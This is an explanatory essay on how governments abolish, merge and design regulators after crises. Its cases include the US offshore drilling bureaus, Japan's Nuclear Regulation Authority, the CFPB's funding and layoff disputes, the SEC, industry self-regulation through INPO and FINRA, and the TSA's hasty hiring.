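In April 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum announced that he would recombine the two bureaus, and he signed the order on 10 July. The Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* puts leasing and safety under one director again but leaves the revenue office separate. The stated aims are to remove duplicate management and improve safety. The new agency has since completed its first seabed mining lease sale (The Maritime Executive's *Trump Administration Auctions Deep Sea Mining Areas at 20 Cents Per Acre* (2026)).

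Burgum's order dismisses the old concern about conflicts between leasing and safety on the grounds that reviews had blamed the disaster primarily on companies, not on how MMS was organised. But that is only part of what the commission found. Even if an agency's structure does little to explain one blowout, it can still make another more likely.

Walter Cruickshank, who worked for the offshore regulators for more than 40 years, said that after the split gave safety its own bureau, a safety official automatically attended the regular meetings of department heads. Previously, safety had largely come up only after an incident. He told Northey and Stevenson (2026), in *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*, that a merged agency could keep safety just as prominent if its leaders wanted to. The same article reports that the two bureaus had shrunk from 1,500 employees under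 President Biden to about 1,000, and that the administration proposed 874. Those cuts may well matter more than the merger. In July, senior Democrats asked Congress's auditors to examine the merger and the cuts, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (Office of Rep. Jared Huffman, 2026).

In his book, Carrigan describes a cycle in which a government combines duties in one agency to improve coordination, a disaster makes the combination look corrupt, the government splits the agency, and years later somebody complains that the parts don't coordinate.

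### Japan after Fukushima

The case for a structural fault was much stronger in Japan. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency inspected the country's reactors but belonged to the industry ministry, which promoted nuclear power. A second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, was supposed to check the agency's work.

After the meltdowns of March 2011, Japan's parliament appointed its first independent commission of inquiry, chaired by the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa. The commission interviewed more than 1,100 people and reported in July 2012 that the accident was man-made. It found that the plant's owner, TEPCO, and the other power companies had captured their regulators. The companies knew more about reactors than the officials did. The officials were also reluctant to order improvements, because that would suggest that the existing plants were unsafe and invite lawsuits.

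According to the report, the Nuclear Safety Commission told the companies in 1993 that they didn't need to plan for a long loss of all electrical power, and then asked them to write the justification. The report also described how TEPCO and the safety agency had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the Fukushima site could cut off its power, but the agency didn't make TEPCO fix this.

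In his introduction to the English version, Kurokawa went further and traced the disaster to Japanese habits such as reluctance to question authority. The American political scientist Gerald Curtis objected that if culture is to blame, nobody has to take responsibility. He was right that the introduction was weaker than the report, which gave evidence of what specific officials had done.

In June 2012, shortly before Kurokawa reported, parliament passed the law creating a new regulator. On 19 September the government closed both old bodies and opened the Nuclear Regulation Authority. It is attached to the environment ministry, but ministers can't direct its decisions. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners for five-year terms with the consent of both houses of parliament, and can dismiss them only on narrow grounds. The authority can apply new safety standards to old reactors,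 a power its predecessor lacked.

Most of the authority's first staff, about 480 people, came from the bodies it replaced. The government could hardly have found that many nuclear specialists elsewhere. To weaken old loyalties, the law barred officials from returning to ministries that promoted nuclear power, though it allowed exceptions in the first five years.

The 2012 law also limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with one extension of up to 20 years if the authority approved. In May 2023, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had raised fuel prices, parliament loosened the limit. Operators may now exclude from the count years in which a reactor stood idle for reasons such as a safety review or a court order, so a reactor that was idle for 12 years could run until 72 years after it started. The industry ministry now decides on extensions, and the authority reviews each ageing reactor's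 safety at least once a decade from its thirtieth year.

The commissioners approved the change by four votes to one. The dissenter, the geologist Akira Ishiwatari, said it was not based on any new scientific finding and did not improve safety. The authority's staff had also discussed the plan privately with the industry ministry before the commissioners took it up.

This looks like a partial return to the old arrangement, but it doesn't prove that the industry has captured the new regulator. Parliament made the change openly, and the authority had said in 2020 that how long the country uses its reactors is a question of energy policy. In November 2024 the authority formally rejected a restart for the first time, because an active fault might run beneath the reactor, at Tsuruga.

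### Three replacements in Britain and South Korea

Britain's Financial Services Authority supervised the soundness of banks and how they treated customers. After the run on the mortgage bank Northern Rock in 2007, the authority's own auditors found that it had assigned too few people to the bank, met the bank's managers too rarely and kept poor records. In June 2010, five weeks after taking office, the chancellor, George Osborne, announced that he would break up the authority. Since April 2013 the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, has supervised the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority has overseen how firms behave.

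The diagnosis was that the authority's concern about customers had crowded out its concern about solvency. This argument predated the crisis, and the former Bank of England official Michael Taylor had proposed two regulators in 1995. But the Netherlands had already divided the work in a similar way, and its government still had to rescue several large financial groups in 2008. Political pressure probably also contributed to the failure. In 2005 the prime minister, Tony Blair, had complained that people saw the authority as "hugely inhibiting of efficient business".

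Public Health England, which ran laboratories and tracked outbreaks, was mainly a scientific agency, not a regulator, but its abolition shows what can happen when a government closes an agency during an emergency. The health secretary, Matt Hancock, announced the decision on 18 August 2020, between the first and second waves of COVID-19. Many of the agency's staff had already learned of it from a newspaper. Ministers and their allies blamed the agency for slow testing, although its chief executive had pointed out that Hancock's department set the testing strategy. Richard Murray, who led the King's Fund, a health research charity, said the agency appeared to have been "found guilty without a trial". The public inquiry into the pandemic didn't begin its hearings until 2023. The agency's staff spent the worst winter of the pandemic preparing for their employer to close, and what is now the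 UK Health Security Agency took over the work in October 2021.

The South Korean ferry Sewol sank on 16 April 2014, killing 304 people, most of them pupils from one school. The ship was overloaded and its cargo badly secured. An association of shipping companies was responsible for checking its loading. The coast guard handled the rescue badly. Its first boat picked up the captain and crew while hundreds of passengers waited in their cabins, as they had been told to.

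President Park Geun-hye announced on 19 May 2014 that she would disband South Korea's coast guard. That November, its rescue and patrol work went to a new safety ministry and most of its criminal investigations went to the police. Her successor, Moon Jae-in, restored it as a separate agency in July 2017. The change had given most officers a new parent organisation and lower status, but it could not have made ferry companies load their ships properly.

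### How politicians place blame

*Crisis Exploitation* (2009), by Boin, 't Hart and the political scientist Allan McConnell, examines what politicians gain from such announcements. It defines crisis exploitation as the deliberate use of a crisis to change how much support office-holders or policies enjoy. After a crisis, politicians compete to persuade people of their account of how serious it is, what caused it and who is responsible. They do this in two contests at once, one between office-holders and critics who try to blame them, and the other between defenders of a policy and people who want to change it.

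The article compares 15 crises, including Hurricane Katrina and the 2004 Madrid bombings. Leaders tended to do better if the public thought the cause was outside the leaders' control, if they had recently taken office, and if experts rather than politicians dominated the inquiry. Fifteen varied cases can't establish rules, and the article presents these patterns as ideas to test.

Blaming a regulator's structure is attractive in both contests. The government admits that it failed, which the public already believes, but attributes the failure to an organisation that somebody else may have designed. Osborne could blame an authority set up by his opponents, and Salazar could blame one that dated from the Reagan administration. Park could not distance herself from the failure in this way. She accepted final responsibility in the same speech in which she disbanded the coast guard, and many Koreans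 remained angry about her own conduct on the day of the sinking.

A diagnosis can be true even when it suits the politician making it. Osborne had obvious reasons to blame Labour's regulator, but the regulator had also supervised Northern Rock badly.

### What abolition costs

Abolishing a regulator is easy to announce but expensive to carry out. The minister can announce it in one speech, the public understands it at once, and few people want to defend the agency. But the Institute for Government estimated in 2019 that creating a new British government department costs about £15 million in the first year, plus up to £34 million in lost productivity while staff adjust. Regulators are usually smaller, but they face the same kinds of disruption.

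The larger losses, of people and knowledge, don't appear in a budget. Experienced people leave when they don't know whether they will have a job, and the best engineers and lawyers can usually find another one soonest. Files get lost or become unreadable when computer systems change. An inspector who knows which plant manager hides problems may never have written it down. Staff at other agencies also have to find out whom to call.

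A government can reduce these losses by transferring staff together, but then it keeps the people and habits it complained about, which is a serious drawback if capture was the problem. Japan accepted this drawback and tried to change the officials' incentives. Britain did something similar in finance. Osborne persuaded the Financial Services Authority's chief executive to stay and prepare the break-up. A year before the break-up took legal effect, the authority divided its supervisors into two groups, which let them find problems with the new arrangement while they still worked for one organisation.

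### Telling a structural fault from a convenient culprit

Anyone who blames a failure on a regulator's structure should be able to name a decision that would have gone differently under another structure. Kurokawa's commission met this test by showing that regulators had asked companies to justify a gap in the rules. Park had no such example, since the coast guard's place in the government doesn't explain why its crew failed to get the passengers out.

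It also helps to check whether anyone made the same complaint before the crisis. Eisaku Sato, a former governor of Fukushima, had called for Japan to separate its nuclear inspectors from the industry ministry years before the accident. In the American case, Carrigan found no earlier bill to split MMS. An old complaint can still be wrong, but nobody devised it to deflect blame for this crisis. How soon a reform follows the crisis is, on its own, a poorer guide. Japan passed its law before the parliamentary inquiry reported, and the inquiry then supported the law's main idea.

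Comparing the failed regulator with others can quickly expose a weak diagnosis. If countries that already had the proposed structure suffered the same failure, as the Netherlands did in 2008, that structure isn't enough to prevent it. Regulators that had the old structure and avoided the failure are just as informative, though people seldom look for them.

A reader can judge whether the plan will change anything by checking who will control the new body's budget, who can overrule its decisions, and whether its head can refuse a licence that a minister wants. If the same people will do the same work for the same boss, the reform is mostly a change of name. Even then it may have some value, as Cruickshank's account of the department's meetings suggests.

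A regulator may also have failed because it did what the politicians who instruct and fund it wanted. *Why Agencies Fail*, a political scientist's blog post, argues that MMS did what members of Congress from the Gulf states expected when it sped up BP's permits. If that's right, a new agency would have come under the same pressure. Politicians rarely offer this explanation, because fixing the problem would mean changing their own behaviour.

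The answers will often be mixed, and a minister may have to act before getting them. In that case, it makes sense to start with steps that are easy to reverse. The minister can replace the agency's head, give its safety staff a separate line of command and protect their budget, then wait for the inquiry to finish before closing anything.

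## Setting a new regulator's powers, money and independence

A minister can quickly replace a bad agency head, but changing the law that created the agency takes a new majority. Legislators who create a regulator after a crisis are therefore setting rules for later governments, some of which will dislike the agency and try to weaken it. The law has to specify what the regulator is for, whether it approves activities beforehand or punishes harm afterwards, who appoints and dismisses its heads, and where its money comes from. It also has to specify how the regulator relates to state or regional law, how courts review its decisions, and whether it ends on a set date.

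### The choices in a founding law

A broad mandate lets a regulator deal with products that nobody had thought of when the law passed, but it also lets each new head reinterpret the job. In the United States, it also risks being too vague to authorize major actions. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022, the Supreme Court has expected clear permission from Congress before an agency takes a step of great economic or political importance. If Congress wants a regulator to be able to stop a whole industry, it should say so in the law. It should also decide which duties are compulsory, because courts can more easily enforce what an agency "shall" do than what it "may" do.

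In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell compared safety rules set in advance with lawsuits brought after harm occurs. He argued that lawsuits work well if the company understands the risk better than officials do, can pay for the damage and can't easily escape blame. Rules work better if the harm could exceed everything the company owns, or if victims would struggle to trace it to its source. The strictest form of advance rule is to require approval before sale. This can prevent irreversible harm, but it gives officials a reason to be slow, because the public blames regulators for approving dangerous products but seldom for delaying useful ones.

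A regulator with a single head can decide quickly, and everyone knows who is responsible. A board with staggered terms changes direction more slowly, because a new government has to wait for vacancies. Board members who disagree can also publish their objections. But a board can deadlock or lose its quorum, the minimum number of members it needs to act. The National Labor Relations Board couldn't decide cases for most of 2025, after President Trump dismissed one of its members.

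If a legislature votes on a regulator's budget every year, it can use the vote to correct a bad regulator, or to underfund a good one because an industry has complained. Fees from companies avoid the annual vote, but they make the regulator dependent on those companies if they can choose a different regulator. The Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the savings banks it oversaw. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its bank's charter to come under that office.

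Pre-emption means that federal law displaces state law on the same matter. Companies often demand it in return for accepting a federal regulator, because they would rather follow one set of rules than 50. If the federal regulator later stops enforcing its rules, the states can no longer step in with their own. Congress can avoid this by setting a federal minimum and letting states set stricter rules.

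Court review protects companies from careless regulation, but it can stop even a careful regulator from acting, as the clause that apple growers wanted in 1938 would have done. Two US Supreme Court rulings of June 2024 have made the wording of a regulator's founding law more important. In *Loper Bright* the Court told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, though Congress can still expressly leave a term for the agency to define. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* it held that people accused of securities fraud have the right to a jury when the SEC seeks fines, so the SEC can't impose those fines through its own judges.

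A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. It forces a review, which suits a power that legislators designed in a hurry. But it can also end a programme that almost everyone supports. In 2006 Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security temporary authority over security at chemical plants that terrorists might attack. Congress kept extending it until July 2023, when one senator, Rand Paul, blocked an extension that the House had passed by 409–1, and the inspections stopped.

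### Two explanations of agency design

Economists and political scientists disagree about why governments structure regulators as they do. One account is that governments delegate power to make their promises believable. Suppose a government wants private companies to build a telephone network and promises to let them charge enough to recover the cost. Once the cables are in the ground, the government can win votes by forcing prices down. Companies foresee this and don't build. They are more likely to believe the promise if the government gives control of prices to an agency that ministers can't instruct.

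Gilardi (2002), in *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies*, tested this account on 33 regulators in seven West European countries. He scored each regulator's formal independence from 0 to 1, based on the status of its heads, its relations with government and parliament, its control of its own money and staff, and the powers it held. He expected more independence in countries that relied heavily on foreign trade and investment, and in industries that governments had recently opened to competition. He also expected independence to depend on how many parties or institutions could block a change of policy, but did not predict whether a larger number would raise or lower it.

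Regulators of economic activities did tend to be more independent, although national institutions altered the pattern. Britain's telecoms regulator scored 0.74 for independence and its food regulator 0.41, but its medicines regulator scored 0.70, above its financial regulator at 0.56. European Union law also required governments to separate telecoms regulators from telephone companies, which would produce some of this pattern whether or not ministers cared about credibility.

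The theory fits safety regulators less well. Governments need credibility most when they want cooperation they can't compel, such as foreign investment, but they can compel a drug company to test its drugs. After a crisis, a government may still want to convince the public that the rules will stay strict once memories fade. An independent agency could help, but Gilardi didn't test whether it does.

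The political scientist Terry Moe gave a much less flattering account in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989), which claims that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective." The groups that win a fight over a law know their opponents will one day control the government, so they tie the agency down with detailed rules and shield it from politicians, including friendly ones. The losing groups usually still have enough votes to demand concessions. They want the agency to fail, so they ask for extra appeals, cumbersome procedures and divided authority.

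One of Moe's cases was the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which Congress created in 1972. The law required the commission to invite outsiders to draft its safety standards, and the commission issued few in its early years. A government trying to make a believable promise would have no reason to add such a procedure.

David Lewis, another political scientist, studied American agencies created between 1946 and 1997. He found that Congress was more likely to shield a new agency from the president when Congress and the president were at odds, and that agencies created by presidential order had less protection. This supports Moe's account of why legislators insulate agencies. It is weaker evidence that opponents deliberately design agencies to fail, since distrust of a president is enough to explain the shielding.

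### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

In her 2007 article *Unsafe at Any Rate*, Elizabeth Warren, then a Harvard law professor, pointed out that nobody could buy a toaster with a one-in-five chance of burning down the house, but lenders could sell a mortgage with the same chance of leaving a family homeless. Several federal agencies had some authority over lenders, but they focused more on banks than on borrowers. Warren proposed a Financial Product Safety Commission, modelled on the Consumer Product Safety Commission that Moe had criticised.

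The mortgage market collapsed within months. In 2009 the Obama administration adopted her idea and, like her, proposed a board. In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress instead gave the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau a single director, who would serve a five-year term and whom the president could dismiss only for cause. It also let the bureau draw its funding, up to a cap, from the Federal Reserve, the central bank, so that banks couldn't lobby Congress to cut its budget each year.

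The bureau took over responsibility for 18 existing consumer laws and also enforces a new ban on "unfair, deceptive, or abusive" practices. It writes rules, examines large banks and many other lenders, and sues companies that break the law, but it doesn't approve financial products before companies sell them. States may adopt stricter protections, and their attorneys general can also enforce the federal act.

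Opponents shaped the law, as Moe would expect. Car dealers won an exemption, and banks with assets of $10 billion or less kept their old examiners. Congress barred the bureau from capping interest rates and let a council of other financial regulators veto its rules by a two-thirds vote, though the council has never done so. In May 2011, before the bureau had opened, 44 Republican senators demanded that Congress replace the director with a board and take control of the bureau's budget. They said they would block any nominee for director until it did, but Congress made neither change.

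The Supreme Court reviewed both of the unusual protections. In *Seila Law* (2020), the Court decided by five votes to four that the president must be able to dismiss the director at will. It struck down the clause on dismissal but allowed the bureau to continue. Chief Justice John Roberts suggested that Congress could instead turn the bureau into a commission. On his first day in office, in January 2021, President Biden used the ruling to obtain the resignation of Trump's director.

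The funding survived a legal challenge. Payday lenders argued that the Constitution required Congress to vote on the money regularly, and an appeals court agreed in 2022. The Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two in May 2024. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that Congress only has to pass a law that identifies a source of public money and what an agency may spend it on.

But the bureau's design and the lawsuits both rested on the assumption that its director would want it to work. The Federal Reserve must transfer the amount that the director judges "reasonably necessary", so the money depends on the director asking for it. Trump put his budget director, Russell Vought, in charge of the bureau on 7 February 2025, according to the bureau's inspector general (Federal Reserve OIG, 2026). In July Congress cut the cap on these transfers from 12 percent to 6.5 percent of the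 Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for labour costs, according to Congress's audit office (GAO, 2026).

In November 2025, Justice Department lawyers concluded that the Federal Reserve had no money the bureau could request. The law lets the bureau draw on the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings", which the lawyers read as profit after interest expenses, and the Federal Reserve was making a loss. Vought accepted that reading and declined to request more funds. Three federal judges have since rejected it, as Mondaq's *Third District Court Rejects OLC’s Interpretation Of CFPB Funding Statute* explains. One objection was that the lawyers had subtracted interest but no other expense. In September 2026, a judge in Oregon ruled for 22 states and the District of Columbia that the director has a duty to request funds. Her ruling was the first of the three to rest partly on the Constitution,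 according to Legal 500's *Court Vacates CFPB Director’s Bid To Zero Out Funds* (2026).

Vought had also tried to dismiss most of the staff. In April 2025 the bureau sent layoff notices to more than 1,400 people, which would have left about 200 (WBHM, *CFPB staff layoffs can proceed, appeals court rules*). A panel of appeals court judges allowed the layoffs in August. In December the full court set aside the panel's decision and blocked the layoffs again while it reconsidered the case. In June 2026 the court sent a new plan back to the trial judge without deciding how far a president may shrink an agency that Congress created (Consumer Finance Monitor, *D.C. Circuit Sends CFPB Restructuring Dispute Back to District Court*, 2026).

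The bureau still lost 679 employees, almost 40 percent of its workforce, through retirement and voluntary departures from January 2025 to July 2026, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, published in December 2026. The new plan would cut its workforce by 67 percent. Officials closed 83 percent of the examinations under way and dropped 57 percent of enforcement cases. After setting its new priorities, the bureau started one enforcement case, compared with 8 to 56 a year previously. Its leaders told GAO that they wanted to reduce the burden on companies and respect the legal limits on the bureau's authority.

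They also planned to leave more supervision to states that have and use "ample authority", but didn't define the phrase or name the institutions it would cover. Meanwhile, the bureau stopped taking part in joint examinations with states. Because Congress left the states' laws in place, states can continue supervising on their own, though with less help.

The Senate confirmed none of these leaders as CFPB director. American law normally limits an acting head to 210 days, but a nomination extends the period. In November 2025 Trump nominated Levenbach, and a spokesperson called it a "technical nomination" that would keep Vought in place (Roll Call's *Trump nominates CFPB leader, but Vought’s ‘not going anywhere’* (2025)). Vought's time as acting director ran out on 1 August 2026. His deputy, Mark Paoletta, took over while another nominee, Brian Johnson, waited for a committee vote (Consumer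 Finance Monitor's *Paoletta Becomes CFPB Acting Director* (2026)).

Congress never voted to abolish the bureau. Its founders had protected it well against a hostile Congress, but much less well against a hostile director. The most effective remaining protections were the compulsory duties in its statute, which employees, consumer groups and states could ask a court to enforce. These protections worked slowly, and courts could not stop experienced examiners from leaving.

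### The contrast with the Securities and Exchange Commission

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) of 1934 has the more conventional design.

| Choice | SEC, 1934 | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Honest disclosure and fair securities markets | Consumer finance laws and a ban on abusive practices |
| Before or after | Registration first, penalties for fraud later | Rules, examinations and lawsuits |
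| Heads | Five commissioners, at most three from one party | One director |
| Dismissal | No clause | Only for cause, until 2020 |
| Money | Annual vote by Congress | Federal Reserve, up to a cap |
| State law | States kept their own securities laws | States may go further and enforce the federal act |
| Courts | Appeals courts review its orders | Courts review its rules and try its lawsuits |
| End date | None | None |

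A company has to register its securities and disclose the facts investors need, but the SEC doesn't decide whether the securities are a good investment. This made the law easier for business to accept than one requiring the SEC to approve securities on their merits. Congress also left much of the daily discipline of brokers to the stock exchanges, under the SEC's supervision.

Opponents helped to choose the regulator. The first bill would have put stock exchanges under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), whose officials already administered the 1933 law on new securities. Wall Street distrusted those officials and preferred a new body. It got one, the SEC, but Roosevelt moved two FTC commissioners, James Landis and George Mathews, there. Moe's theory explains why the exchanges wanted a different agency, but that doesn't mean the agency they got was weak.

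Congress probably left out the clause on dismissal deliberately. In 1926 the Supreme Court had backed the president's power to dismiss officials, and it didn't uphold the FTC's protection from dismissal until 1935, a year after Congress created the SEC. Lawyers later assumed that SEC commissioners had the same protection. The Court relied on that assumption in a 2010 case about the audit board that Congress had created in 2002, because neither side disputed it. So for decades the SEC's independence depended partly on presidents choosing not to test it.

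Regulators have had less independence over their annual budgets. In 2010 the Senate's version of Dodd-Frank would have let the SEC keep and spend its own fees, but the final act left its budget with Congress. The same law gave a new agency the financial freedom it denied the SEC. A bargain between groups explains this more easily than a theory of good regulation does.

### What protection a new American agency can have

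*Trump v. Slaughter*, the June 2026 ruling on the dismissal of FTC commissioners, ruled out the alternative to a single director that Roberts had suggested in *Seila Law* six years earlier, a commission whose members are protected from dismissal. Commission members now have no more protection than a single director if their commission makes binding rules, decides cases against companies or sues them for the government. Lower courts will have to decide which other commissions exercise executive power.

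Putting the old clause in a new law would probably achieve little. The Supreme Court noted that in earlier cases it had struck out the invalid protection and kept the rest of the statute. A Congress that agreed to strong powers only because the regulator would be independent could therefore end up giving those powers to the president. Congress could try to prevent this by making the powers lapse if a court strikes out the protection, but then a lawsuit could disable the regulator.

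The ruling may still let Congress protect some officials from dismissal by the president. The majority observed that not every office Congress creates carries executive power, and cited an earlier case that treated powers "of an investigative and informative nature" differently. A board that investigates accidents and publishes findings, without making rules or punishing anyone, therefore has a better chance of keeping its protection than a regulator does. That protection isn't secure, though, and the dissenting justices counted one such board, the Chemical Safety Board, among the agencies at risk. The Court also didn't decide whether the president can dismiss judges of specialised tribunals such as the Tax Court, so Congress might be able to have protected judges hear appeals against a regulator.

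Placing a new regulator inside the Federal Reserve is unlikely to protect its leaders from dismissal. *Trump v. Cook*, the ruling that protected the Federal Reserve's governors, relied on the special history of central banking. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) explains that the decision was also only interim. The Court held that Governor Lisa Cook was entitled to notice and a chance to respond before dismissal, but did not decide whether Trump had a good enough reason. The consumer bureau is already inside the Federal Reserve System, and its director still lost protection from dismissal in 2020.

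The majority argued mainly that presidential control makes an agency accountable, because voters know whom to blame. Roberts added that an agency free from the president often becomes more obedient to Congress, and the pressure on offshore drilling regulators shows that this can be a real danger. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, saying that Congress had built bodies such as the SEC to use nonpartisan expertise and predicting that "chaos will follow", the ABA Journal reports. Both arguments can be right, since voters may find it easy to hold a president responsible for an agency that has become less expert and changes course every four years.

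Congress can still protect a regulator's work without protecting its heads from dismissal. It can set qualifications for them and require the Senate's consent. It can also fund the regulator automatically, set deadlines for compulsory tasks, require published reasons for dropping them, and let states sue when the regulator does nothing. These measures make dismantling an agency slower and more visible. They can't make an unwilling director enforce a law energetically, because courts usually let the executive choose which cases to pursue.

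None of this limits legislatures elsewhere. Japan's nuclear commissioners still have protected terms, and European governments can still give a regulator the independence that Gilardi measured.

### Letting the industry run its own body

A government can also leave part of the job to a self-regulatory organisation, which an industry runs or pays for and which sets and enforces rules, often under a public regulator. American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Every company that operates a US nuclear power plant is a member.

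INPO sends teams of engineers and experienced staff from other companies to each plant about every two years. The teams watch people at work, compare what they see with the industry's best practice, and give the plant a rating from 1 to 5. The companies' chief executives learn the ratings at a private meeting, where the head of a badly run plant has to face the others.

The title of Joseph Rees's study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), comes from the nuclear industry's view that another serious accident could turn the public against every reactor. Each company therefore had a reason to care how the others ran theirs. Because the companies mostly didn't compete for customers, they could more easily tell each other about their mistakes. They also had a financial incentive, because the industry's mutual insurer required INPO membership and considered INPO's ratings when it set premiums.

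Peer pressure was not always enough, and INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting sufficient improvement. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the public regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a damning letter to the owner's board, and the company's two top executives soon left. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depended on the NRC's power in the background.

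The main objection to INPO is secrecy. Companies speak more frankly if their reports stay private, but people who live near a plant can't read the industry's assessment of it. A public-interest group sued for INPO reports held by the NRC and lost in 1992, when a federal appeals court let the government withhold information that companies give it voluntarily and don't normally publish. Outsiders also find it hard to measure INPO's effect. American reactors had far fewer emergency shutdowns by the 1990s, but the NRC had tightened its rules over the same period. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid, which neither INPO nor the NRC had prevented.

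The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers, relies much more on legal force. It was formed in 2007, when the brokers' existing association merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that policed the exchange's members. Congress had authorised such associations in 1938 and at first let members deny outsiders their trade discounts, which made it expensive not to join. Today almost every firm that deals with the public must belong to FINRA. It examines its members and can fine them or bar them from the business. Its members fund it, but the SEC approves its rules and hears appeals.

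Industry money lets FINRA employ specialists without using taxes. Critics object that it also makes FINRA depend on the firms it disciplines. Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known investment fraud, had held senior positions in FINRA's predecessor. In 2009, FINRA's own review found that its examiners had missed chances to uncover his fraud and another large one. The SEC had missed Madoff's fraud too, so FINRA's failure doesn't prove favouritism.

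Voluntary schemes without penalties have a poorer record. After a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical companies started the Responsible Care programme. The business scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that members were reducing their pollution more slowly than comparable non-members. Firms could benefit from the programme's reputation while doing little, because nobody expelled them.

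The commission on Deepwater Horizon wanted the oil industry to set up a safety institute like INPO, the nuclear power industry's safety body. It noted that oil companies, unlike nuclear operators, compete and guard their technology, and that their trade association lobbies against regulation. The commission advised the companies to keep the institute separate from the association, but in 2011 the association set up the Center for Offshore Safety inside its own organisation.

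People have since proposed a body based on the financial one for AI, where a few frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, hold most of the expertise. In the United States, the government would probably need the power to overrule such a body. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private organisation probably can't have the final word on who may work in an industry. After *Slaughter*, the officials who could overrule an AI body would probably be commissioners whom the president can dismiss.

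## Getting a new regulator to work

A regulator may have no staff, office or rules to enforce on the day a president signs the law creating it. Somebody has to lead it and hire people. Its officials then have to write secondary rules, the detailed requirements that fill in the statute. They usually have to publish a draft and answer comments before the rules become binding. They also need data on which companies they oversee and where the worst risks are, and inspectors to check what those companies do. The first enforcement case is important even if it is small, because other companies learn from it what the regulator will punish.

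The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took two years to complete these steps. It opened in July 2011, a year after Dodd-Frank became law, but had no director, and without one it couldn't supervise payday lenders and other companies that weren't banks. President Obama appointed a director in January 2012. The bureau announced its first enforcement case that July, when Capital One agreed to refund about $140 million to customers its call centres had misled.

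### The Transportation Security Administration

Before September 2001, private companies working for the airlines screened passengers at American airports. Sixty-nine days after the attacks, Congress passed a law that created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and ordered it to replace those companies' staff with federal employees. The deadlines were 19 November 2002 for passenger screeners and 31 December for baggage screeners. TSA began with 12 employees and borrowed executives from other parts of government and from private companies. In March 2003 it joined the new Department of Homeland Security (DHS), whose auditors later examined TSA's hiring.

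The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) sought a contractor to recruit airport screeners before anyone had settled how many were needed. It told bidders to assume anything from 28,000 to more than 50,000, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Transportation Security Administration's Management Controls* (2005). NCS Pearson, a testing company, won the contract in February 2002 with a plan to hire 30,000 people through its existing offices for $104 million. Within a month TSA decided that it wanted assessment centres within two hours' drive of candidates' local airports. It told the company to open about 150 temporary ones, apparently without working out the cost. One, at a four-star resort in Telluride, Colorado, cost almost $40,000 per person hired, according to Government Executive's *Management flaws cited for cost hikes on screener hiring contract*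 (2006).

TSA met both deadlines. It hired about 56,000 screeners from 1.7 million applications, at 5,000 a week in the autumn of 2002. But the recruitment contract ended up costing $741 million, and government auditors found $298 million in charges that lacked adequate documentation.

The agency was also supposed to check fingerprints and compare names with terrorist watchlists before anyone started work. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *A Review of Background Checks for Federal Passenger and Baggage Screeners* (2004) looked at 193 screeners whose files contained the relevant dates, and about two-thirds had started before anyone evaluated their fingerprint results. In February 2003, TSA staff collected more than 500 boxes from NCS Pearson and found unsorted forms for over 20,000 screeners, which the company had never sent off for the fullest check. At one airport, 12 of 13 screeners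 who failed the fingerprint check kept active badges for another 89 to 255 days. TSA also wrongly dismissed some screeners, and it reinstated 129 of the 309 who challenged their dismissal.

TSA had planned more checks than the old system, which required only fingerprints. But it fell short even of the old rules, which required airlines to evaluate a new screener's fingerprint results before that person started screening. TSA cleared most of the backlog by October 2003, after a congressional subcommittee set another deadline. The auditors found that the original deadlines had driven most of its management decisions. They couldn't say what hiring through NCS Pearson's existing offices would have cost, since TSA would have needed more screeners than the company had planned for in any case. Haste doesn't fully explain TSA's problems. HSToday reports that in 2016, with no such emergency, TSA awarded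 a recruitment contract worth up to $290 million, and auditors concluded that it had mismanaged that one as well.

Most regulators don't have to hire on this scale, because they inspect other people's work instead of searching bags themselves. But they often need specialists who are much harder to find than screeners. If a legislature sets a deadline only for filling the posts, managers have a reason to put off work the deadline doesn't cover, such as background checks.

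### Merging 22 agencies

DHS opened with nearly 250,000 employees from 22 agencies, including the Customs Service, the Coast Guard and the Federal Emergency Management Agency. Many of these agencies had duties with little connection to terrorism. The Coast Guard, for example, also enforces fishing rules, inspects ships and limits the damage from oil spills.

Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast (2006), in *Crisis bureaucracy*, argue that the merger that created the Department of Homeland Security weakened the older duties of the agencies it absorbed. President George W. Bush first opposed a new department, then pressed for the largest possible version and pledged that it would need no extra money overall. Agencies that took on security work without matching budgets had to take people and equipment from their older duties. Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast also suspect that the White House wanted to weaken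 some of this older work for reasons of domestic policy, but they leave it to historians to determine how deliberate this was.

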